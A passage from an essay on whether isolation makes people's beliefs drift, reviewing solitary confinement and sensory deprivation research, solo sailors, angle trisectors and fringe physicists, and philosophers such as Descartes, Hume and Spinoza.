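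One of the Colorado researchers answered the critics in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). The prisoners had reported far more distress than people outside prison do, so they can't have been hiding all of it. The emergency counts were also too broad, because the team had counted an episode as psychotic even if a clinician mentioned only past hallucinations. One man with a long history of self-harm accounted for many episodes, which weakens Grassian's calculation because it seems to treat each episode as independent.

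The reply also notes that about twice as many men had emergencies in the psychiatric prison as in solitary, yet nobody would conclude that psychiatric care is harmful. But the most severely ill men are sent to the psychiatric prison, so the general population is a fairer comparison, and men there had far fewer emergencies. The researcher concedes that the team should have reviewed the men's mental health records and checked the emergencies against what the men had said about themselves. Without those checks, the study can't rule out serious harm to a minority.

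Conditions in Colorado were also milder than in many other places. Prisoners could earn televisions and more family visits, and those who did were far from totally isolated. The reply advises against applying the results to harsher prisons.

An earlier meta-analysis found no significant effect of solitary confinement on psychosis, but Luigi and colleagues did find one. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the earlier analysis taking about half or more of its results on psychological symptoms from the Colorado study. Their own analysis gave Colorado the same weight as other studies and used only its first three months.

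A more recent review, *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025), looked only at solitary confinement used as punishment. It found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 23 percent higher odds of receiving it. Prisoners held in it were also more distressed and harmed themselves more. In a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, this kind of confinement was the strongest risk factor for self-harm, raising the odds about tenfold.

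The one study in the review that compared paranoid thinking found no difference between punished prisoners and the general prison population. It also found more obsessive-compulsive symptoms among the punished prisoners, which fits Grassian's description of minds that get stuck. But the study had only ten people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference.

### Persuasion in the dark

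Researchers have measured changes in belief more directly in sensory deprivation experiments, in which volunteers spend hours or days with very little to see, hear or touch. The best-known experiments began in the 1950s at McGill University under the psychologist Donald Hebb. Myers and colleagues describe paid volunteers lying on a cot in frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs that extended past their fingertips, with only the noise of a fan to listen to. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported that the volunteers' thinking suffered and that they began to hallucinate.

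The McGill team also played recordings arguing that psychic phenomena are real. Isolated volunteers moved further towards belief than people who heard the same recordings under ordinary conditions. The isolated volunteers heard these arguments when they had almost nothing else to listen to. They did not invent the belief themselves, although the experiment is often described as showing that isolation makes people credulous.

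Peter Suedfeld, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tested persuasion more carefully. For *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (1963), he recruited people with neutral opinions about Turkey and the Turks. Some spent about a day in darkness and silence, while others had a fairly normal day. Everyone then heard a strong argument in favor of the Turks, followed by a slightly weaker one against them. The isolated people changed their opinions more, and the change was largest among those whom a sentence-completion test had classed as "concrete" thinkers, who handled information in simple, less integrated ways. The isolated people also judged the material more favorably, but didn't remember it any better.

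Suedfeld had predicted this result because he thought isolated people would accept one of the two opposing arguments and reject the other instead of integrating them. That's plausible, but the favorable argument was also the stronger one, and people who had never thought much about Turkey could reasonably have a somewhat better opinion of the Turks after hearing it. To show that isolation made people worse at weighing evidence, an experiment would need to make the favorable argument stronger for half the participants and the unfavorable argument stronger for the rest, and test whether isolated people followed the stronger argument less often.

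Another experiment, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation*, found that deprivation did not increase persuasion. The belief under attack was a cultural truism, one so widely accepted that people rarely hear anyone dispute it. The proposed explanation is that deprivation normally increases persuasion by disrupting people's counterarguments, and people have few ready for a belief they have never had to defend. If that is right, isolation increases persuasion most when a person would otherwise have argued back.

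The US Army ran the largest of these projects. Myers and colleagues randomly chose 176 soldier volunteers to spend four days in dark, soundproof cubicles, while another 176 lived almost normally. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early. The isolated group did worse than the control group on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, and its less intelligent members were easier to influence with propaganda.

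The men often saw vivid images in the dark, as the McGill volunteers had. Darkness alone seems to be enough to produce these images, which are the most famous effect of isolation. Soldiers from the control group reported images just as often, and just as vivid, after a short time in a dark cubicle, and the isolated men's images did not become more frequent or intense as the days passed.

Isolated soldiers also had a stronger desire to hear information, even when it contradicted their initial beliefs. We would expect the opposite if isolation made people defend their opinions more stubbornly. Four days may be too short for isolation to have that effect, or stubbornness may have another cause.

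None of these experiments recorded what beliefs people formed on their own. The volunteers were more open to a message from outside, but someone reasoning alone has to come up with the idea as well as accept it.

### Alone at sea

Sailors who cross oceans alone have long reported strange experiences. Joshua Slocum, the first person to sail around the world alone, wrote that a pilot from Columbus's ship *Pinta* steered his boat through a storm while Slocum lay ill after eating plums and white cheese. Glin Bennet, a British psychiatrist who studied competitors in the 1972 single-handed transatlantic race, recorded sailors who saw or heard things that were not there. Suedfeld includes lone voyages among the most dramatic evidence on isolation, but calls this literature anecdotal.

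Solitude is only one possible cause. Solo sailors have nobody to take over the watch, so they often sleep in short stretches for weeks, and severe sleep loss can cause hallucinations by itself. Illness, fear and cold make hallucinations more likely. To separate these causes, researchers could compare solo sailors with two-person crews who slept equally little and faced similar weather.

The episode Slocum described was also a brief failure of perception, and he did not return with a theory about the *Pinta*. Donald Crowhurst's logbooks are more relevant because they contain long chains of argument.

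The dates suggest that stress mattered a great deal. Crowhurst had been alone for more than six months when Nigel Tetley's boat sank on 21 May 1969. Crowhurst was then likely to win the prize for the fastest voyage, and the winner could expect experts to examine his logbooks. He began his long treatise about a month later. Solitude alone doesn't obviously explain why he began it so soon after the threat of exposure arose.

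But his stress and his isolation were connected. He couldn't discuss what troubled him most with anybody, because anyone he told might have exposed him. The fraud would have isolated him in this way even at home. Someone working at a desk could be isolated in the same way, for example if they have staked their reputation on a theory and dare not admit a doubt about it.

### From the cell to the desk

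Most of the evidence from prisons concerns distress. Of the 26 results that Luigi and colleagues broke down by type of symptom, 17 concerned anxiety or depression, four concerned hostility and five concerned psychosis. The psychosis results combine delusions with hallucinations and confused thinking. The Colorado researchers measured eight broad areas, of which only psychosis and cognitive impairment have much to do with belief or reasoning. Cognitive impairment covers abilities such as memory and concentration, so a prisoner could do well on those tests and still hold strange beliefs.

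Many of the effects on perception probably don't carry over to people who work alone at home either. They have daylight, a bed and usually a telephone, and they can ask a neighbor whether he heard a noise too. Unlike prisoners, they chose their solitude, can end it, and have no guard with power over them.

There is less evidence on reasoning, but some of it may apply to people who reason alone. Isolated soldiers did worse on complex tasks, and a theorist who sleeps badly and sees nobody may also make more mistakes. In the toy model of drift, more mistakes would mean larger random nudges at each step. Doubling the size of the nudges would double the spread after 100 steps, from 10 to 20 without correction and from 2.3 to 4.6 with a correction strength of 0.1. So poor thinking would do much less damage to someone who still had a way to catch their errors.

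The persuasion experiments may matter more for someone who is alone but has one regular source of conversation, which could be an AI reflection partner. In several of the experiments, isolated people were easier to persuade, and the Army's volunteers wanted to hear even information they disagreed with. Nobody has shown that ordinary solitude has the same effect as a day in darkness, but if it does, a lonely user might accept both sound objections and bad theories more readily than other people would.

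## How do cranks arrive at their theories, and how alone are they?

Cranks fit the popular picture of a lone thinker drifting into strange beliefs better than prisoners do, because they choose to spend years on a theory that hardly any expert accepts. Martin Gardner, an American writer on mathematics and pseudoscience, called them "hermit scientists" in 1950 and published a book about them two years later. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) quotes his list of their traits. Gardner considered their almost total isolation from their colleagues the most important. He also wrote that they tend towards paranoia. A crank thinks he is a genius and his colleagues are blockheads, believes that they persecute him, attacks the most famous scientists, and often writes in his own jargon.

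Gardner thought that neglect only strengthened cranks' convictions. If so, isolation and the theory reinforce each other, and we can't tell from his list which came first. In a passage reprinted in Leiter Reports' *On "Cranks"* (2010), he says that cranks have "no fruitful contacts with fellow researchers", not that they live apart from other people. This is close to epistemic isolation, but it's also nearly true by definition, because someone who took colleagues' objections seriously would probably have repaired or dropped the theory before Gardner heard of it.

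### Letters from angle trisectors

Underwood Dudley, a mathematician at DePauw University, collected nearly 200 attempts to trisect the angle, or divide any angle into three equal parts using only a straightedge and compass. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that this is impossible. Trisectors are unusually useful for studying how people drift into strange beliefs because none of them can turn out to be right.

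*Co dělat, když se objeví třetič* (Dudley, 1985), the Czech translation of an article on what to do when an angle trisector turns up, describes the typical trisector as an old man who heard about the problem at school and believes he solved it in retirement. A retired civil servant in Düsseldorf reported working on it for 12,000 hours over 40 years. Few trisectors knew much mathematics beyond school geometry, and they took "impossible" to mean that nobody had managed it yet. Bill Rollins Jr., a retired highway engineer in Maine, fits the description well. According to the Press Herald, he learned of the problem from a teacher as a boy and published his solution at 97.

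Many trisections are good approximations, which makes the error hard to see. One construction from 1933 amounts to the formula sin(*A*/3) = sin *A* / (2 + cos *A*). For 90 degrees, it gives exactly 30. For 60 degrees, it gives about 20.3 instead of 20, which is hard to notice with a protractor. It goes badly wrong only with wide angles, giving about 35.3 degrees instead of 40 when *A* is 120. Someone who checks a few ordinary angles will find his belief confirmed.

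Trisectors had plenty of correspondents. In 1951 an 82-year-old in Detroit sent his constructions to about 100 universities and prominent people, including Einstein. He got more than 60 replies and quoted some of them in his next mailing. A chemistry teacher told Dudley that 250 people had examined his construction without finding a mistake. Dudley had found one, but couldn't get the teacher to discuss it. Another man had a letter from a mathematics professor saying he couldn't find any error. Dudley suspects the professor wrote this to get rid of the man.

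Dudley found that specific objections rarely worked either. If he pointed out a mistake, the trisector came back with a longer and more complicated proof, and after enough rounds no human reader was willing to check it, though a computer proof checker could keep going. Trisectors who were shown Wantzel's proof responded with equally baffling refutations of it. One in Guyana wrote that a scholar's explanation had almost shaken his faith, until he had a revelation that trisection requires a fourth root rather than a cube root. This replaced exactly the step that ruled out his construction, because a straightedge and compass can produce square roots, and so fourth roots, but can't in general produce the cube roots that trisection needs.

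Dudley eventually had more success with a polite letter. He congratulated the trisector on a close approximation and enclosed a computer printout of its error at every third degree from 0 to 180, along with some other people's approximations. One recipient, a New Jersey engineer who had written a book of more than 250 pages, replied that he was content with an approximate solution and would stop working on it. He could see the error in the printout without following a proof, and he could still be proud of his approximation.

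That may matter a lot. A lonely man in his seventies told Dudley he had worked on trisection mainly to win respect, and was delighted when the local paper printed a photograph of the two of them shaking hands. But Dudley gives no success rate for his letters, and some people who stopped writing to him may have found someone else to write to.

His collection also misses people who sought correction early, since anyone who accepted the correction had no reason to print a book. The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* reproduces a 1996 message from a seventh-grade teacher who thought they had found a trisection, wasn't sure, and asked who could check it.

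### An electrician against Einstein

Bob Berenz, an electrician in South Miami, retired from a hockey team at 48 and used his free time to design an invention, some kind of superconductor, according to the radio program This American Life. He hadn't studied physics since high school, so he got out his books to learn the basics and came across something he couldn't understand or resolve. A student would probably have asked a teacher, but Berenz concluded that E = mc² was wrong and that every Nobel Prize-winning physicist had missed the error.

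Berenz sent a paper to a physics website, which rejected it outright. He concluded that physicists are so used to difficult mathematics that they fail to understand a simple idea. He then took a year off work to find an audience. His wife supported them both, and said that her failure to understand the theory didn't make it false. Robert Andrew Powell, a former teammate who reported on him, couldn't follow the reasoning either and felt unqualified to object. Berenz had people around him who cared about him, but none of them could tell him where he had gone wrong.

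Powell told Berenz about the "crackpot index", a satirical quiz by the mathematician John Baez that gives points for things like comparing oneself to Einstein. Berenz had already taken it and decided that he was technically a crackpot, but this didn't trouble him because he thought physicists looked down on anyone without their training. The quiz also gave him no reason to change his mind about the physics, since it tests whether a person resembles a crank, not whether the theory is wrong. Baez adds that people email him asking for help working out the details of their theories, which chatbots will now do for anyone who asks.

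Months later, Powell found a nuclear physicist, Brant Watson, who was willing to read the paper. Watson's main objection was that Berenz kept confusing momentum with energy. Momentum is mass times velocity, so its units are kilograms times meters per second, while energy has units of kilograms times meters squared per second squared. Because their units differ, the two can't be equal, just as a length can't equal an area.

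Berenz didn't waver when Powell passed this on, so Powell arranged for the two men to meet. Watson said he had marked the confusion about ten times in the paper. Berenz denied having made it, then said that he didn't want to get into that part and that it wasn't the issue. He argued instead that a fundamental law should explain itself, and that the amount of calculus physicists have to learn shows that physics has gone wrong. By this point his reasoning left no way to correct him, because any objection precise enough to expose his mistake would have to be technical, and he counted technical difficulty as evidence against physics.

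Watson argued badly too. He brought up schizophrenia and claimed that there would be no radios without Einstein's equation. But engineers were sending radio signals before Einstein published it in 1905, and Berenz had built an FM transmitter when he was 12. Afterwards, Berenz said Watson had talked "the party line" and hadn't seemed all that bright.

Powell traces Berenz's stubbornness to a lifetime of success. Berenz had taught himself to repair cars and televisions and learned most of his trade from books, so he had good reason to trust his own judgment. But a badly wired circuit fails when someone switches it on, and he had no such test for the physics he did at his kitchen table. When the year ended, he went back to work and set the physics books aside to rebuild a car. Powell doesn't say whether Berenz ever changed his mind.

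### Jim Carter's smoke rings

Jim Carter, the central figure in Margaret Wertheim's book *Physics on the Fringe*, did run experiments. *Outsider Physicists* (Glenn, 2011) quotes an interview in which Wertheim, a science writer with a physics degree, said she came across one of his books in 1993. Carter believes all matter consists of "circlons", ring-shaped particles like coiled springs. According to Kirkus Reviews, he rejects Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and quantum theory. Physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing Wertheim's book in The New York Review of Books, says the idea came to Carter in the 1970s, when he was diving for abalone and saw his breath rise in a perfect ring of bubbles. A day's catch could pay for a week at home working on the theory.

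Carter later built an apparatus from garbage cans and rubber sheeting to make long-lived smoke rings. He took their stability as proof that circlons could be stable too. But smoke rings would behave the same way whatever atoms are like, so the experiment could not have counted against his theory. According to Physics World's *crackpots and consequences*, one of his theories does make a testable prediction, but testing it would require a space mission.

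Wertheim told Carter that about 130 years earlier, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and Peter Tait had also proposed that atoms were rings or knots in a fluid, and had also used smoke rings to study them. Carter hadn't learned this in decades of work. Thomson and Tait were among the best-connected scientists in Britain, so a person doesn't have to be isolated to have the idea. They found no convincing evidence for it either, and other physicists dropped it, though Tait's study of knots grew into a branch of mathematics. Carter kept his version for decades. Judging by this comparison, isolation has less to do with how a strange idea starts than with how long someone holds on to it, but two cases a century apart can't establish that.

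### A crowd of lone theorists

Carter could have found plenty of company. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, an association for people who reject mainstream physics, had 121 presenters at its 2010 conference. For *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017), Andrew Bartlett attended three such conferences and interviewed 17 participants. A database associated with the Alliance listed 2,290 people, whose average age was 65. The movement has its own journals, prizes and an online archive, viXra, which accepts nearly every paper that isn't vulgar, libelous, plagiarized or dangerously misleading.

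Gardner's hermits had found one another by the time Bartlett met them, but they had little in common except their opponents. One presenter would argue that the Earth is expanding, and another that electricity rather than gravity shapes the universe. A participant told Bartlett that they would never organize around one theory "because they're all promoting their own pet theory". Collins and colleagues call this "pathological individualism", in which people prize individual brilliance and see no need to balance it against the judgment of a community. The Alliance declares that it accepts no authority except logic and data. Collins and colleagues point out that if its members really lived by this, nobody could rely on anyone else's measurements. The Alliance split in two in 2014.

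Dudley once ran a small version of such a meeting by post. He put a trisector in Ohio in touch with one in Texas, and after some letters, each decided that the other's work made no sense. Both had a point, but neither seems to have doubted his own construction. *How my theory explains everything* (Nettle, 2018) describes an experiment that found something similar among ordinary people. Participants solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers. A few minutes later, the researchers showed them some of their own answers and reasons as if they were another person's. Those who didn't notice rejected them slightly more than half the time, especially when the answers were wrong. So a room full of cranks may contain many capable critics, but their criticism only helps a crank who listens to it.

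Fringe physicists sometimes correct each other. When a speaker at the 2014 conference seemed to support the idea that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, several members objected that this came from the Bible and not from observation. A member told Bartlett that some skeptical engineers came to accept relativity once Einstein's corrections worked for GPS satellites. Others in the Alliance argued that they could get the same corrections without relativity. Collins and colleagues didn't count how often an objection changed anybody's mind, so the impression that this seldom happens rests mainly on how many incompatible theories coexist.

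The same is true of some professionals. Wertheim found a 2003 conference on string cosmology, with a future Nobel laureate presiding, more bizarre than any Alliance event. Dyson agrees that the string cosmologists had no sure way to settle who was right, because no experiment constrained them.

Some fringe groups do unite around a theory. The Thunderbolts Project, which promotes the "electric universe", drew more than 200 people to a conference and has a joint experiment with over a million dollars in funding. Unlike the Alliance's members, its members can build on each other's work, but sharing a theory gives them no obvious reason to question it.

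Bartlett could only meet cranks who go to conferences, and those who only write letters or blogs have few ties to other cranks. His fieldwork therefore shows that some cranks have company, but not how many do.

### Does scientific training protect people?

At least nine of the 23 presenters at the Alliance's 2014 conference had doctorates in physics or a related subject. That is a far higher share than in the general population, but people who have never studied physics rarely write physics theories. To learn whether training protects people from becoming cranks, a researcher would have to compare trained and untrained people who were equally eager to explain the universe.

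Engineers are also common on the fringe. At one electric universe conference, at least 11 of the 31 speakers were engineers. Michael Berry, a physicist who edited a Royal Society journal, told Collins and colleagues that engineers' sound intuitions about electromagnetism may make relativity harder for them to accept. Their training, like Berenz's experience with wiring, may make them confident in a neighboring subject without teaching them how to find their mistakes there.

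Even eminence in the relevant subject doesn't reliably protect scientists from error. The best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who came to promote large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. According to Big Think, Prosper-René Blondlot measured the speed of radio waves in 1891 as 297,600 kilometers per second, within one percent of the modern value. Twelve years later, he announced the discovery of N-rays, a new kind of radiation that turned out not to exist.

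Arthur Eddington's case is more revealing about isolation, because Dyson saw it firsthand. Eddington had led the 1919 eclipse expedition that confirmed Einstein's general relativity. In his last years at Cambridge, he also lectured on his own "Fundamental Theory", which was meant to explain particle physics and cosmology. Dyson says Eddington guessed the theory's consequences rather than calculating them. Eddington was surrounded by physicists and knew that they disagreed. He warned his students, "This is not generally accepted and you don't have to believe it." His training didn't prevent him from adopting the theory, though it may have helped him stay honest about how others saw it.

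Status can also silence critics. The 1933 trisection formula came from a university president. Dudley suggests that the president may have shown it to his mathematics department and that nobody objected because teaching jobs were scarce that year.

Old age is another possible explanation for eccentric views that emerge late in life, but the views may not be new. Collins and colleagues point out that retired scientists have free time and no career left to risk. Some may have held their odd views for decades and felt able to publish them only after retiring.

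Formal safeguards may protect scientists from error more than training does. Nettle describes a comparison of large clinical trials of heart treatments before and after 2000, when researchers had to start registering their planned analyses in advance. The share that found a significant benefit fell from 57 to 8 percent. Expert teams ran the trials in both periods, so expertise alone hadn't prevented the earlier optimism. Other things may have changed around 2000, but a drop that large is hard to explain without the new rule.

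### When the outsider has a point

The best defense of outsiders is that scientific institutions do reject good work. For long periods, physicists didn't consider the foundations of quantum theory a respectable subject, and Collins and colleagues say that refereed journals wrongly dismissed David Bohm and others who worked on it. The historian David Kaiser argues that research from this half-respectable fringe later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography. *The Science Police*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the ecology professor Mark Vellend heard the same objections from both a reviewer at *Nature* and colleagues at a conference. He wondered whether ecologists judge studies by how well the results fit conventional wisdom.

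Bohm and Vellend were trained scientists whose papers at least reached reviewers. Grigori Perelman didn't submit his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of space, to a journal. He posted it online, where other mathematicians checked and confirmed it. But he was already highly respected, so they had good reason to spend time on it.

An unknown amateur can't count on that. Dudley says that many mathematics departments throw cranks' papers away or file them under a label like "nuts". This is safe with trisections, since Wantzel's proof rules them all out. No such proof rules out every amateur theory of matter or the universe, so an amateur with a correct theory might appear in these sources only as another crank, if he appeared at all.

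## Do philosophers who work alone build stranger systems?

Some philosophers have become famous for theories that almost nobody believes. Their books survive, and often their letters do too, so we can see how isolated they were and what their critics told them.

### Hume's dinner and Descartes's heated room

*Conclusion of This Book*, which ends Book 1 of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), describes where Hume's own reasoning led when he followed it as far as he could. He pictures himself as a "strange uncouth monster" whom society has driven out, and says that even after his most careful reasoning he can give no reason for believing the result. Earlier in the book, he argues that anyone who draws a conclusion must allow for the chance that they made a mistake, then for the chance that they misjudged that chance, and so on until no confidence is left. One reply is that later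 checks can also raise confidence, since people sometimes overestimate how often they go wrong.

This is nearly the reverse of belief drift, because Hume's opinions "loosen and fall of themselves" when nobody else approves of them.

Hume recovered by dining, playing backgammon and talking with friends. After three or four hours, his doubts seemed "cold, and strained, and ridiculous". But his friends hadn't answered those doubts, and he admits that reason couldn't. The same evening might have made a sound discovery seem just as ridiculous. His story suggests that company pulls people back towards ordinary beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right.

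Hume also noticed that solitary study can raise confidence. Elsewhere in the book he could hardly believe anything, but when he examined one point closely, he forgot his skepticism and modesty and wrote that things were "certain" or "undeniable". This rise in confidence resembles the mere-thought effect.

René Descartes had argued for reasoning alone a century earlier. In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), he recalls a winter day alone in a heated room in Germany, when he decided to discard the opinions he had grown up with and rebuild his knowledge on firmer ground. He argued that a building designed by one architect is usually better than one that several people have patched up. He also thought that a majority vote proves little about truths that are hard to discover, because one person is more likely to find them than a whole nation. But he warned that most people shouldn't copy him.

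A philosopher who builds a system alone may repeat the same mistake throughout it. Descartes did look for critics, with help from the friar Marin Mersenne, and he printed their objections with his *Meditations* in 1641. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that the argument seemed circular. Descartes relied on his clear ideas to prove that God exists, and he trusted those ideas because God exists and would not deceive him. Descartes replied at length and kept the argument. He had already written in the *Discourse* that critics hardly ever raised an objection he hadn't foreseen. He may have been right, but a person who believes this can be close to reasoning alone even with excellent critics.

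### Collins's map of philosophers

Randall Collins, an American sociologist (not the Collins who studied fringe physicists), spent 25 years on *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). He recorded who taught, knew and attacked whom among philosophers in Europe, the Islamic world, India, China and Japan, and ranked them by how many pages they get in standard histories. According to Ralph Schroeder's review, the book has 56 diagrams of these networks, covering 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor philosophers. The major ones had the most links, according to the philosopher Anthony Quinton in his review for The New York Review of Books.

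According to Furmuzachi's *On Networks and Dialogues*, Collins found that only three of 136 major philosophers, about 2 percent, made their mark outside any network. They were Wang Ch'ung in first-century China and, in the fourteenth century, the Japanese Zen mystic Bassui Tokusho and the Arab thinker Ibn Khaldun. Quinton thinks Giambattista Vico in Naples and Bernard Bolzano in Prague were also isolated, and that Collins should have ranked them as major rather than secondary. Adding them would raise the count to five of 138, or 3.6 percent.

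The isolated philosophers' ideas don't seem especially strange. Wang argued against ghosts and omens, and Ibn Khaldun explained the rise and fall of dynasties by how strongly their supporters held together. Descartes's most famous solitary discovery wasn't unusual either. He argued that he couldn't doubt his own existence, because doubting it required him to exist. Quinton notes that Augustine, Shankara, Ibn Sina and Fichte made the same argument.

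But Collins could easily have missed many isolated philosophers. As *Standing with Intellectual Giants* objects, he relied on institutions to decide which ideas were great, and institutions may favor their own members. Steve Fuller, otherwise an admirer, says Collins makes explicit the sociology already in academic philosophy's official histories. A recluse with no pupils to promote his work is unlikely to get many pages in those histories. Famous people's friendships are also better documented, which would give them more recorded links even if they had no more friends. So Collins's map shows that isolated philosophers rarely become famous. To learn whether they build stranger systems, he would have needed to include the forgotten ones and rate how strange everybody's ideas were.

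Collins also has an unusually broad idea of company. In a passage that *Intellectual Networks* quotes, he writes that "the group is present in consciousness even when the individual is alone". This fits Newton, who wrote the *Principia* with expert readers in mind. But if imagined colleagues count as company, hardly any educated person is ever alone, and the theory becomes hard to test.

Philosophers can also have links to a network without being corrected by it. Arthur Schopenhauer studied under Fichte and had the support of Goethe's circle. Collins recounts in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002) that Schopenhauer lectured in Berlin in 1820, when Hegel was becoming the leading philosopher there, and failed to attract attention. Other philosophers saw his theory, that the world is at bottom a kind of will, as a variation on Fichte, and they ignored him until the 1850s.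 But he had published the theory by early 1819, so decades of neglect can't explain how he came to hold it. The neglect might explain why he never gave it up, though philosophers with large audiences rarely give up their systems either.

Contact with other philosophers may even make a philosopher's views stranger. Collins argues that a field has room for only about three to six competing positions, so ambitious thinkers have to distinguish their views from any that resemble them. Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger both came from the network around the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, but by the 1930s each man's movement regarded the other's work as the most meaningless kind of philosophy. Contact pulled people towards a shared view in the toy model of drift, but rivals competing for attention may push each other away from one.

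Quinton thinks Collins overstates the role of ambition. He says that philosophers care whether their ideas are true, and that many of the great ones could have won more fame or money in other work. The two explanations are compatible, because a philosopher can sincerely believe several things and develop the one nobody else has written about.

### Recluses and well-connected thinkers

Baruch Spinoza built a strange system and was isolated in some ways, but his case doesn't show that isolation made his ideas strange. Amsterdam's Portuguese Jewish community expelled him in 1656, when he was 23, and he later lived in rented rooms and ground lenses. In his *Ethics*, he argues that only one substance exists, which he calls God or Nature, that people and tables are ways in which this substance exists, and that nothing could have happened differently. His unorthodox opinions may have caused the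 expulsion, so we can't assume that isolation came first. He also had friends who met to study his drafts, and he exchanged letters with Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society.

Gottfried Leibniz was much better connected. He worked for the court of Hanover, wrote to more than a thousand people and visited Spinoza in 1676. He concluded that reality consists of infinitely many mindlike units, called monads, that never affect each other. They appear to only because God arranged from the beginning that their histories would match. In 1686 Leibniz sent a summary of his developing philosophy to Arnauld, who replied that much of it alarmed him. Over several years of letters, Leibniz clarified his views but kept most of them. It is debatable whether Spinoza's single substance or Leibniz's infinitely many are stranger.

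Friedrich Nietzsche gave up his professorship in 1879 and spent most of the next decade in lodgings in Switzerland, Italy and France. During those years he developed the idea of eternal recurrence, that everything that happens will happen again in exactly the same way, forever. *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) lists it with Leibniz's monads as an idea that was never part of any society's common sense. But the ancient Stoics, who had schools, pupils and rivals, taught a version of it. Scholars also disagree about whether Nietzsche meant it literally or as a test of how a person feels about life. He was often ill and suffered a mental collapse in 1889, which makes his last writings poor evidence about the effects of solitude.

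George Berkeley published his main theory at 25, while a fellow of Trinity College Dublin. He held that mountains and tables exist only as ideas in minds, including God's. He was a sharp critic of other people's reasoning, and later attacked the infinitely small quantities in Newton's calculus.

We can't conclude from four famous philosophers whether isolation makes strange systems more common, because someone else could pick four who support the opposite conclusion. But these four do show that a philosopher can build a strange system without being isolated.

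### A subject without tests

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks every detailed theory of how the mind fits into the world is bizarre, meaning that most people without special training would confidently reject it. A bizarre theory can still be true, and he points out that relativity is bizarre too.

Pain illustrates the problem for materialists, who think everything is made of physical stuff. If pain is a particular state of the human brain, then a Martian whose body ran on hydraulics couldn't feel any, even if it screamed when injured. If pain is whatever plays the right role between injury and behavior, then a suitably arranged system of beer cans and windmills could be in pain. David Lewis proposed that pain is the state that normally plays this role in the relevant population. But then whether someone is in pain could depend on who else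 is alive, and killing some of those other people might end the pain.

The alternatives also conflict with common sense. Descartes thought that people have immaterial souls but animals don't, and that animals therefore feel no more than machines do. Idealists such as Berkeley deny that a material world exists. Schwitzgebel thinks attempts to combine or reject these views are bizarre too. He concludes that common sense contradicts itself on this subject, so no consistent theory can satisfy all of it.

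No experiment seems able to settle which theory is right. Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to refute Berkeley, but Berkeley would have expected him to feel the stone. Carnap imagined an idealist and a realist measuring a mountain, and could think of no measurement on which they would disagree. Someone who has drifted in a subject like this may never find evidence of it. Schwitzgebel still thinks some views are better than others. For example, he gives almost no credence to the idea that people have souls for exactly 17 minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday.

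Schwitzgebel's evidence has a weakness similar to Collins's, because it comes mostly from philosophers famous enough for us to read. There may be sensible systems that nobody published or remembered. Schwitzgebel replies that a thoroughly commonsensical system should find at least a few readers, if only among philosophers who want to attack it. He also limits his claim to well-developed theories, which is reasonable but lets him set aside philosophers who stay close to common sense by declining to answer the hardest questions.

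If working among colleagues and critics produced agreement, today's academic philosophers should mostly agree. The 2020 PhilPapers survey received responses from 1,785 philosophers, 23 percent of those contacted. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest gave other answers, and respondents could endorse more than one.

| Question | Most popular answer | Second | Third |
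|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% | |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59% | Yes, but it is not compatible with determinism, 19% | No, 11% |
| Would you survive if a teletransporter rebuilt you from new matter? | No, 40% | Yes, 35% | |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue, 37% | Duty, 32% | Consequences, 31% |
| What is the external world? | Real and knowable, 80% | Dependent on minds, 7% | We can't know, 5% |

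Even if the most popular answer about the mind is correct, nearly half of these philosophers don't accept it. They read many of the same books, and journals and conferences give them plenty of chances to meet objections. Schwitzgebel suggests imagining that you have to defend your theory of the mind for six days against several leading philosophers, along with Kant, Hume and Aristotle. Anyone who doesn't expect to win should probably be less confident in it.

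The survey measures disagreement rather than idiosyncrasy. Someone who thinks the mind isn't physical has hundreds of allies in the survey alone, and even Berkeley's side has 117 respondents. A private system would be counted among the "other" answers, so we can't tell from these figures how many philosophers hold one.

### Does reflection make beliefs more reliable?

Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher who studies knowledge, doubts that careful reflection improves beliefs as much as philosophers tend to assume. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues against the view that we must reflect on a belief before we can properly rely on it. If every belief needed this scrutiny, the conclusions we reached by reflecting would need it too, and so on without end. If we may rely on those conclusions without examining them, it's unclear why we can't do the same with some ordinary beliefs.

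He also draws on psychology. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. A shopper who reflected on her choice would probably have found reasons to feel surer of it without getting closer to the real cause. On this view, Descartes might have spent his day in the heated room approving beliefs without knowing where they came from.

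One good reply is that the regress argument only refutes the claim that every belief needs reflection, so reflection could still help with many beliefs. The stockings experiment tests whether people can detect hidden influences on a choice, which is a different task from finding a mistake in a written argument. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias in Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiment, which suggests that how people reflect matters.

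Ernest Sosa, another American philosopher, defends reflection by comparing a thinker to a hunter. A good hunter aims well and also judges which shots are worth taking. Reflection can help people decide when they know too little to form an opinion. Kornblith could answer that people may also misjudge how much they know. A hunter sees which shots missed, whereas a metaphysician might reflect for 40 years without learning which of his judgments were wrong. I think the replies succeed for proofs and for claims that someone can test, and mostly fail for systems like Spinoza's.

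### Isolation, subject matter or originality?

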